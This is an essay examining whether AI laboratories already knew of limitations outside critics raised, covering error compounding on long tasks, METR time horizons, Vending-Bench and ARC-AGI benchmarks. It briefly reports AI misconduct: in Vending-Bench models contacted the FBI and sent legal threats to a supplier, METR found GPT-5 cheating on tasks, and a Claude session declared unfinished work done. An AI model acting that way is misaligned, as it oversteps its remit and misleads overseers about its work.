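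But this is a different fault from catastrophic forgetting, because a network can remain able to learn new tasks and still forget old ones. Resetting little-used units might help with both faults if the network stored new skills in the reset units and left the others unchanged. This may be what Sutton means by the ideas behind the method. The networks in the *Nature* experiments were also tiny compared with the trillion-weight network that he and Javed hope to build. A researcher at a frontier laboratory could have read the paper in 2024 and still not known whether the method would stop a language model from forgetting.

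## Did the laboratories know that models become unreliable on long tasks?

The best-known explanation of why language models fail at long tasks came from Yann LeCun when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. At a debate at New York University in March 2023, he showed a slide with the words "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed". An autoregressive model writes each token based on the tokens before it, including those it has written. LeCun argued that each new token has some chance, e, of leading the text away from every correct answer. If nothing leads it back, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls towards zero as the answer gets longer.

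OpenAI had publicly admitted in 2020 that GPT-3 lost coherence over long passages. LeCun explained the cause and proposed an alternative. Demin's *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of notes on a talk LeCun gave that July, describes this alternative as a system that predicts how the world will change and picks the actions that should achieve its goal. LeCun worked at Meta, which also trained large language models, so he was not an outsider in the way that Marcus and Patel were, although he was attacking the method his own industry relied on.

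### Sixty-nine steps or 693

The same argument works for the steps of a task. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p and a single mistake ruins everything. The chance of surviving t steps is pᵗ. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate, s, and taking logarithms gives the number of steps a model can manage:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If p, the chance of getting each step right, is 0.99, half of all runs get through about 69 steps without an error. If p is 0.999, half get through about 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion than LeCun's from the same assumptions. An improvement from 99 to 99.9 per cent looks trivial on a short test, but it makes the longest task a model can manage ten times as long.

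The formula assumes that the chance of a mistake is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the model never repairs a mistake. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) discusses a 2024 interview in which the podcaster Lex Fridman asked LeCun whether a model might correct itself as it went along. Sawtell-Rickson writes that LeCun has conceded that the first assumption is a strong one. LeCun nevertheless repeated at a seminar in September 2025 that such models were "doomed", as PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports.

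Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but says the assumptions need to be tested by experiment. Simple arithmetic already gives reason to doubt them. Reasoning models often write more than 10,000 tokens before they answer a hard problem. Under LeCun's assumptions, a model that got half of these answers right could make a fatal mistake only about once in 14,000 tokens. It seems more likely that many mistakes are not fatal.

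### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues, who worked at universities and research institutes in Britain and Germany, tested the assumptions with a task so simple that poor planning or missing knowledge could not explain a model's failures. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

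All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a less than even chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5 per cent to produce that result, far higher than the rate on the first turn, so the model was getting worse as the task went on.

The decline might have come from the longer text or from the model's own earlier mistakes. To find out which, Sinha and colleagues changed the model's past answers in the record of the conversation. When all the past answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion weights were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers put in, the lower accuracy at turn 100 fell. They call this effect of earlier mistakes self-conditioning. They suspect that it comes from training a model to continue a text in the most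 likely way, since a record full of mistakes probably continues with another one.

LeCun's formula therefore overestimated these models' accuracy on long tasks. But Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not become less accurate after earlier mistakes, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 could do only a handful without reasoning, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, could do more than 100. GPT-5 could do 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

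Telling a model to check its work was less effective. In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, it did not fully remove self-conditioning, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that a model asked to reconsider may replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, the year before Sinha's paper, so a laboratory was selling a remedy for self-conditioning before these outsiders had measured it. Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues at Facebook (now Meta) had proposed the underlying idea in 2015, which was to use reinforcement learning to teach language models to recover from their own errors. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves. Sinha and colleagues cite both. They added an experiment that separated the effect of a model's mistakes from the effect of its text's length, and evidence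 that making models larger would not solve the problem.

### The vending machine

In May 2024 John Schulman, then at OpenAI, told Patel in an interview that a lack of long-term coherence might be keeping capable models from doing whole jobs. Nine months later Andon Labs, a small company that tests AI agents, published a test of long-term coherence. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) credits Schulman with the idea on its first page.

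In the simulation, a model runs a vending machine. It starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It has to find suppliers, order goods by email, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash, none of which is hard. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and uses about 25 million tokens. The model receives only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can save notes. Its score is the value of its cash and stock at the end. Each model had five runs, and one person played once, for five hours.

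| Who ran the machine | Average final worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

The best model beat the person by a wide margin on average, but in its worst run it didn't sell a single item. Many of the bad runs began when the model read a delivery date in a supplier's email and tried to stock the goods on the morning of that date, before they had arrived. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but in one run Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that the business had closed, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of cheating it and sent legal threats with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. o3-mini started describing its actions in words instead of issuing commands,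 and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages.

These runs look like self-conditioning in a more realistic setting, because one false assumption stayed in the record and everything afterwards built on it. Recovery was rare but possible. Gemini 2.0 Flash stopped working on the task and wrote hundreds of messages lamenting its situation, then noticed the date on an email, restocked the machine and made some sales.

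Backlund and Petersson argue that running out of memory was not the cause, because they found almost no correlation (0.17) between the day a model's memory filled up and the day its sales stopped. That figure depends heavily on one of the nine models, Gemini 2.0 Pro, without which the correlation is about 0.8. Their other evidence is better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory.

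All of these models are now old. Andon Labs has since extended the simulation to a full year, and *AutoVend* (2026) lists several newer tests in which models run online shops or a supermarket.

### METR's clock

A month after Vending-Bench, METR published the measure that most people now use for long tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, which took people between one second and 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of them and had each model attempt every task about eight times. They then fitted a curve for each model:

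chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability and gives one half at zero. The model therefore succeeds half the time when t equals h, and METR calls h the model's 50 per cent time horizon. β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is measured in the time a person would take, and the model usually finishes much sooner, so a horizon of two hours does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours.

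METR's diagnosis was close to Schulman's. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's post about the results, says that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps. METR's researchers also read through failed runs by two models. A GPT-4 model from late 2023 repeated an already failed action in 12 of its 31 runs, while OpenAI's o1 did so in only 2 of 32. This is direct evidence against LeCun's second assumption, that models never recover. But o1 gave up too early in half of its failed runs.

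Horizons have grown quickly since then. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode with METR's David Rein, gives 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but adds that METR's range of uncertainty ran from 5 to 66 hours. To find the point at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that are too hard for the model, and it was running out of them. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts that model at roughly 16 hours, which is best read as the limit of what METR's tasks could reliably measure.

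| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 55 minutes | *The Ineliminable Anchor* |
| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes; about 3 hours in a later estimate | METR; Lee |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes | AXRP |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5 to 66) | Lee |
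| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | Roughly 16 hours | Faster, Please |

METR changed its tasks in early 2026, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Equal multiples are also not equally hard to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. OpenAI made most of the easier jump between GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, and o1, at about 40. The later rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours is more impressive than the same multiple would be from a starting point of a few minutes.

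### Half the time is not very often

A business that needs a model to succeed four times in five has to give it much shorter tasks than one that accepts success half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80 per cent horizons, the length of task they complete 80 per cent of the time, were between a quarter and a sixth as long as their 50 per cent horizons. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a later METR estimate puts the 80 per cent horizon at about 20 minutes and the 50 per cent horizon at about 55. Naam reads METR's chart as giving Claude Mythos Preview an 80 per cent horizon of four hours.

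If LeCun's formula were correct, the 50 per cent horizon would always be 3.1 times as long as the 80 per cent one, because ln(0.5)/ln(0.8) is 3.1. The success rate would also have a half-life, a possibility Toby Ord examined in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Some measured ratios are above 3.1 and some are below it, so they don't settle the question.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how GPT-5 did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. METR runs each task six times. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures were random slips at a constant rate, fewer than one task in ten would turn out the same way all six times, yet about two thirds did. Many of the failures must therefore have come from something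 about the particular task that GPT-5 could not do.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. METR's researchers concede the first point. Computers mark all the original tasks, few carry a severe penalty for a mistake, and none involves dealing with other agents. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks but were improving on them just as fast as on the others.

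### What the laboratories did about it

Laboratories used the outsiders' tests. OpenAI let METR examine GPT-5 before its release and answered a checklist of questions about the model. METR was looking for signs that GPT-5 could cause a catastrophe, and found many cases of cheating on the tasks, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Anthropic worked with Andon Labs in 2025 to have Claude run a real shop in its office. Google quoted a score on the year-long version of Vending-Bench when it launched Gemini 3 Pro that November.

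The same month, Anthropic's engineers published a post about agents that work for many hours on one project. When they asked Claude to build a complete web application, it tended to attempt everything at once and fill its context window halfway through. In other cases, a later session declared the unfinished work done. The engineers had the first session list every feature the application needed. Each later session built one feature, tested it, saved the code and left notes for the next. This made the model more dependable but didn't explain why it had failed. Anthropic was also trying to fix the model itself, and in January 2026 it advertised for people to build long training tasks.

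### OpenAI counts its own failures

By September 2026 OpenAI could measure the problem on its own researchers' work. Its software sorted the tasks researchers gave to agents by how long a person would have needed, and discarded those with an unclear outcome. OpenAI found that people had stepped in on more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

In November, OpenAI published newer estimates of how often agents succeeded at tasks on their own. Since March, the rate had doubled from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and had risen from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) notes.

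These figures allow a rough check of LeCun's formula on real work. If mistakes compounded at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. A success rate of 46 per cent would drop to about 21 per cent, but OpenAI reports 35. In March, 23 per cent should have dropped to about 5, but the actual figure was 13. The longer tasks may have been easier in kind, but agents succeeded at them much more often than the formula predicts.

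Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, so length mattered less than one might expect from METR's chart. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still needed close supervision, since work that looked finished could contain serious mistakes.

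Naam uses the laboratories' data to argue that METR's horizons are badly misleading about real work. He calculates that agents reached 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and about 9 minutes at Google. Part of the difference arises because METR times people who are new to a project. Kwa and colleagues found that such people took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the staff who maintained it. That could explain all of the 15-fold gap between OpenAI's 16 minutes and Claude Mythos Preview's four hours, but not all of the 33-fold gap in Naam's main comparison, which is between OpenAI's figure and an extrapolation of METR's trend to newer models.

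### Who named it and who measured it

OpenAI employees said in 2020 and again in 2024 that models become unreliable on long tasks, before either of the best-known outside tests existed. An outsider who reported this in 2025 would have told the laboratories nothing new. Kwa and colleagues trace the idea behind METR's measure, comparing AI with human working time, to Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI when he proposed it in 2023. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, is also a former OpenAI employee.

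More than a year before OpenAI released success rates for its own agents, METR and Andon Labs published figures that anyone could compare across companies. OpenAI may have had private figures earlier, but people inside the laboratories paid attention to the public ones. Witkin quotes Zhengdong Wang, a Google DeepMind engineer, who wrote in 2025 that METR's benchmark was "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal".

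The failure has shifted toward work that calls for judgment. In November 2026, METR replaced its overstretched tasks with a set that includes longer and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress that is becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

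## Did the laboratories know that models are weak at abstraction?

The best-known critique of abstraction in AI is by François Chollet, who listed Google as his employer on the paper. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argued that AI researchers were wrong to measure intelligence by comparing programs with people at chess or video games, because a developer can give a program skill at one task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well can probably learn other things too, because they had to learn chess, whereas a chess program's skill is mainly evidence of its programmers' intelligence.

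Google also owned DeepMind, whose researchers had agreed in 2017 with much of what Lake's group said their programs lacked. So by the end of 2019, people in two parts of the company had made a version of this criticism. The company did not necessarily agree with Chollet, who was criticising a habit shared by most of the field and said the field had largely ignored earlier work on measuring intelligence.

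### Intelligence as a rate

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it has not met before. In simplified form, his formula is

intelligence ≈ average of [skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Priors are the information the system has when it starts, and experience is the information it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the final test goes beyond what the system could prepare for. The average covers many tasks, each weighted by how much people value it.

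Suppose two programs each start with 10 units of relevant knowledge and reach the same final score on the same unfamiliar game, one after 10 units of experience and the other after 990. The formula divides by knowledge plus experience, which is 20 for the quick learner and 1,000 for the slow one. If the difficulty is the same for both, the quick learner counts as 50 times as intelligent on this task.

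Chollet conceded that measuring everything a real system already knows would be impractical. He therefore designed a test that requires little knowledge beyond the basic sense of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that he thinks people are born with. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that this ties the definition too closely to one kind of puzzle, so the test may measure only skill at those puzzles. Chollet had admitted in 2019 that nobody had shown that success on his test predicted success at anything else.

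### A puzzle about touching

The test is called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Its first version had 1,000 puzzles, and Chollet kept 200 of them private so that nobody could prepare for them. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The answer is correct only if the height, the width and the colour of every cell are right.

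In one of Chollet's examples, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. A simplified version fits in a row of ten cells:

| | Red starts in | Blue is in | Red ends in |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | Cell 1 | Cell 5 | Cell 4 |
| Second example | Cell 9 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
| Test | Cell 2 | Cell 9 | ? |

Most people would say cell 8, right next to blue. But the rule "put red in cell 4" also fits both examples and gives the wrong answer in the test. To choose the better rule, a solver needs the idea of an object moving until it hits another, and must recognize from two examples that it applies.

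People can solve most of these puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report that Chollet co-wrote, says that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent. In 2019, Chollet wrote that no existing machine-learning technique seemed able to make progress on ARC.

### How long each version lasted

ARC scores over time show that an outside diagnosis of the laboratories' models held for about five years. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, solved only about 5 per cent of the puzzles. Then, in December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent when OpenAI let it use far more computing power.

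The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The foundation checked that at least two members of the public could solve each puzzle. o3 scored 3.0 per cent in May 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 per cent in July 2026.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then win in few moves. The score compares the model's number of moves with a human baseline, so a model can win a game and still lose points for using too many moves. Chollet had suggested something similar in 2019, writing that a better test would measure how much feedback a learner needs.

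The table combines those results with dated scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, the launch score from *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026), and a later score from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The ARC-AGI-3 scores here come from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to a game.

| Version | Date | Model | Score |
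|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3, early version | 75.7%, or 87.5% with more computing power |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
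| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

Models did well on each version of the ARC-AGI test sooner than on the one before. They took about five years on the first ARC-AGI test, about 11 months on ARC-AGI-2 (Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85 per cent in February 2026), and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3. Twice, Chollet's group responded to a high score by finding new tasks that people could do and the best models could not, so the weakness was real and measurable.

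One reason may be that the laboratories adopted the test. *ARC Prize 2025* counts four laboratories that had reported ARC scores in the documents they publish with new models. OpenAI put praise from ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, on Astra's launch page. Adoption also makes the scores harder to interpret, because a company that wants a good result can train its models on similar puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* describes the performance of reasoning models as "constrained to knowledge coverage", meaning that the models reason well mainly about the kinds of things their training covered.

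A system can also reach a high score by using a great deal of computing power. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. This matters because the tests are based on a definition of intelligence as efficiency, although Chollet's formula includes information but not computing power.

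### Why one model scored both 62.7 and 99.9 per cent

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another. The explanation for the difference began with an outside analysis of earlier models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs by the two models, which had scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. It found three recurring reasoning errors, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

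That analysis prompted OpenAI's engineers to read runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, whose low score had puzzled them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

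OpenAI then ran the games with two settings changed, so that Sol kept its reasoning between moves and summarised old material instead of losing it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on those games, so the claim that people can solve all of them does not mean that a typical person gets full marks.

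OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. The outside test uncovered a failure that surprised the company, but OpenAI already had a partial remedy in its products and was better placed than ARC Prize to find that part of the cause.

The Decoder reported ARC Prize's answer that official scores leave out such settings to keep comparisons between companies fair. By September, ARC Prize was publishing results with and without them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The Provider Adapter is the harness that preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations.

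| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra found the rules of nearly every game when it had the adapter, so it cannot have lost most of its points under the standard harness because it was unable to find the rules. It had trouble retaining what it had already worked out, which is closer to the critics' complaints about memory and long tasks than to their complaint about abstraction.

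Preserved reasoning is probably not the whole explanation either. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness at maximum effort. With effort set to none, Astra should have produced little private reasoning to preserve. The condensed history, or some other difference between the harnesses, must have helped a lot, but ARC Prize did not publish separate tests of each feature.

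Better memory also cannot explain the progress from one model to the next. Under the same standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent in July and Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September. Even when Sol could keep its reasoning, it scored only 38.3 per cent on the public games.

Some harnesses contain strategies that the model would otherwise have to work out itself. The Decoder reports that in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game with a handwritten harness, and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. The Provider Adapter supplies memory but no strategy for particular games, so its scores are much less open to the objection that the harness solved the game. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, where the model has to decide for itself what to write down. By December 2026 nobody had closed the gap between scores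 with and without an adapter. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with an adapter and 70.3 without, and that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 and 49.8.

ARC Prize had also expected models to need many more actions than people even after they learned to win. It tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average.

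Astra therefore needed less experience of the games than people did. Chollet's formula divides by that experience together with what the learner already knew. Counting actions leaves out this prior knowledge, which includes what the human testers had learned over their lifetimes and whatever Astra had learned from an enormous amount of training text.

### The right answer by the wrong rule

In October 2025, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and her colleagues published a different kind of check. They tested whether models that solve ARC-type puzzles use the rule the designer intended. They used ConceptARC, a simpler set of 480 puzzles built around 16 ideas, such as inside and outside or above and below. The models had to draw each answer and state the rule in words, and the researchers compared these rules with ones people gave.

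When the grids were given as text, the best models answered correctly about as often as people did, but the models' rules relied on superficial shortcuts, such as "put red in cell 4", more often than people's did. When the grids were given as pictures, the models got far fewer answers right, even though many of the rules they stated were the intended ones. Judging by accuracy alone would therefore overstate the models' grasp of the ideas with text and understate it with pictures.

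This is good evidence that a correct grid does not prove abstraction, but weaker evidence about what happened inside the models, because a model may state one rule and use another. The models also date from 2025, before the large gains on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3.

A later project, *PotARCin* (2026), tests whether a model that has worked out a rule can use it again in closely related cases, so the result doesn't depend on the model's explanation of the rule. It uses puzzles from the first version of ARC, which the best models now solve almost completely. A solver that had learned to put red in cell 4 would soon fail this test.

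### Apple's towers

In June 2025 six researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. Apple trains language models but is not one of the frontier laboratories. The most famous of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one.

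Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, neither kind solved any puzzles. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Telling them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help much.

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, was a joke its human author wrote with an AI. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus calls it error-ridden and says hundreds of thousands of people circulated it. The reply still made two objections that deserve an answer.

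One explanation for the failures was that the models ran out of space. A tower of N discs takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 32,767 for 15 discs. At 10 tokens a move, the full list would take about 330,000 tokens, and Apple allowed 64,000. That limit explains why models failed to write out the largest towers, but not why they were already failing at around eight discs, where the list has only 255 moves and takes about 2,550 tokens.

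The other objection, which is correct, was that some of Apple's puzzles had no solution. In its river-crossing puzzle, a boat that holds three cannot get six or more pairs across under the rules, but Apple still counted these cases as failures. When researchers in Spain repeated the work in July 2025 using only solvable cases, the models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. They still had trouble with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of around eight discs.

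The rest of Apple's result may have less to do with abstraction than with the length of the task. By LeCun's formula, a model that understood the rule perfectly and got each move right 99 per cent of the time would complete all 255 moves in about 8 per cent of its attempts (0.99²⁵⁵). This build-up of small errors would also explain why telling models the method made little difference.

Marcus interprets the result as a failure to generalise, and cites a 2026 study from Tufts University in which models that control robots attempted a version of the tower puzzle. With three blocks, the best of these models succeeded in 34 per cent of attempts, while a hybrid that included a conventional planning program succeeded in 95 per cent. With four blocks, which were new to both, the hybrid succeeded in 78 per cent and the robot models never succeeded. The study shows that the hybrid is better at this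 puzzle, but it is weaker evidence about tasks whose rules nobody can write down, because planning programs are well suited to puzzles with exact rules.

### Are language models a dead end?

In a 2024 interview with Patel, Chollet, who still worked at Google, called language models a dead end on the way to AGI and said that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", because money and attention had gone to language models instead of other approaches. Afifi-Sabet repeated this in 2026 in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. The article also said that no model had come close on Chollet's benchmark, but ARC Prize's own scores contradict that.

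Whether later results refute Chollet depends on what counts as a language model. If he meant models that only predict text and answer immediately, his claim has held up fairly well, since GPT-4o solved about one puzzle in twenty. After o3 succeeded in December 2024, he called it a genuine breakthrough and guessed that it used a neural network to guide a search through possible programs. A year later, ARC Prize (2025) described reasoning systems as a new technology "on par with the invention of LLMs", but maintained that AGI still needed new ideas.

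But o3 was a language model that OpenAI had trained further, and Chollet's complaint was about where the industry was putting its money. The companies he criticised kept funding language models, and in about two years their scores on his first two tests rose from 5 per cent to nearly full marks. That is strong evidence against "dead end" as advice about what to fund. Test scores cannot settle whether another approach would have reached AGI five years sooner.

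When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in its scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Scores improved rapidly within six months. In its post on Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize called the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but did not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and clear endings, and ARC Prize had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. OpenAI's Greg Brockman went further, suggesting that people might look back on Astra as the first AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

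Chollet's proposed solution has held up better than his judgment of language models. In 2019 he proposed that a solver should express each puzzle's rule as a short program, in a special language with built-in concepts of objects, numbers and geometry. ARC Prize found that OpenAI's model Astra invents a compact notation for each game and uses it to record objects, rules and plans. One of its notes reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". ARC Prize calls this shorthand and not a full programming language, but it resembles Chollet's proposal, except that he expected engineers to design the language by hand and Astra created its own.

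In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this "extraordinarily vindicating" because he had campaigned for such symbolic models of the world for nearly a decade. He added that nobody outside OpenAI knew how the system worked or how robust the ability was. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI followed the critics' advice or the notation emerged from training.

The prize contest gives some support to Chollet's view that other approaches deserved more attention. A model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard in 2026, while o3 had scored 3.0 per cent on the test a year earlier. The two scores come from different sets of puzzles, and a system that small is useful for little besides ARC. The contest's winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 per cent on the private puzzles with freely available AI and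 no internet connection, according to her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. The best entry in 2025 had scored 24 per cent.

ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test whether models can come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones.

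## Have outsiders found limitations that the laboratories had missed?

People at the laboratories had voiced some version of each of the critics' four complaints early on. But those complaints are broad enough to be easy to anticipate. A better test of whether the laboratories already knew is to look at narrower findings, such as that a model can recall some facts in only one direction, or that a particular string of letters makes it misbehave.

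### Finding the same thing twice

Even when an outsider publishes first, somebody in a laboratory might have made the same discovery a month later. In 1922 the American social scientists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and oxygen. They argued that a discovery comes once the knowledge it depends on is in place, whoever is working at the time. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further. He thought multiple discovery was normal in science, and that many discoveries seem to have a single author only because everyone else stopped work when the first person published.

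If Merton was right, an outsider who keeps quiet about a limitation gains very little time. But a list of multiple discoveries leaves out everything that only one person found, and a rough calculation shows how much this selection could matter. Merton studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two independent finders and 51 had three. Suppose finders turn up at random, with an average of μ for each possible discovery. The chance that exactly k people make it is then

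P(k) = μᵏe^(−μ) / k!

so discoveries with three finders should be μ/3 times as common as those with two. Since 51/179 is about 0.285, μ is about 0.85. With that average, about 63 per cent of the discoveries that anybody makes would have only one finder. Real discoveries differ in difficulty, and the calculation ignores people who gave up when someone beat them to it, so the figure is only an illustration. Still, a long list of multiple discoveries is compatible with most discoveries having a single finder.

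Laboratories hold back some of their research, so outsiders can't count every limitation that a laboratory also found. The cases below are a biased sample, since people remember them partly because outsiders seemed to find the limitation first. They can show that outsiders sometimes find limitations before the laboratories do, but not how often.

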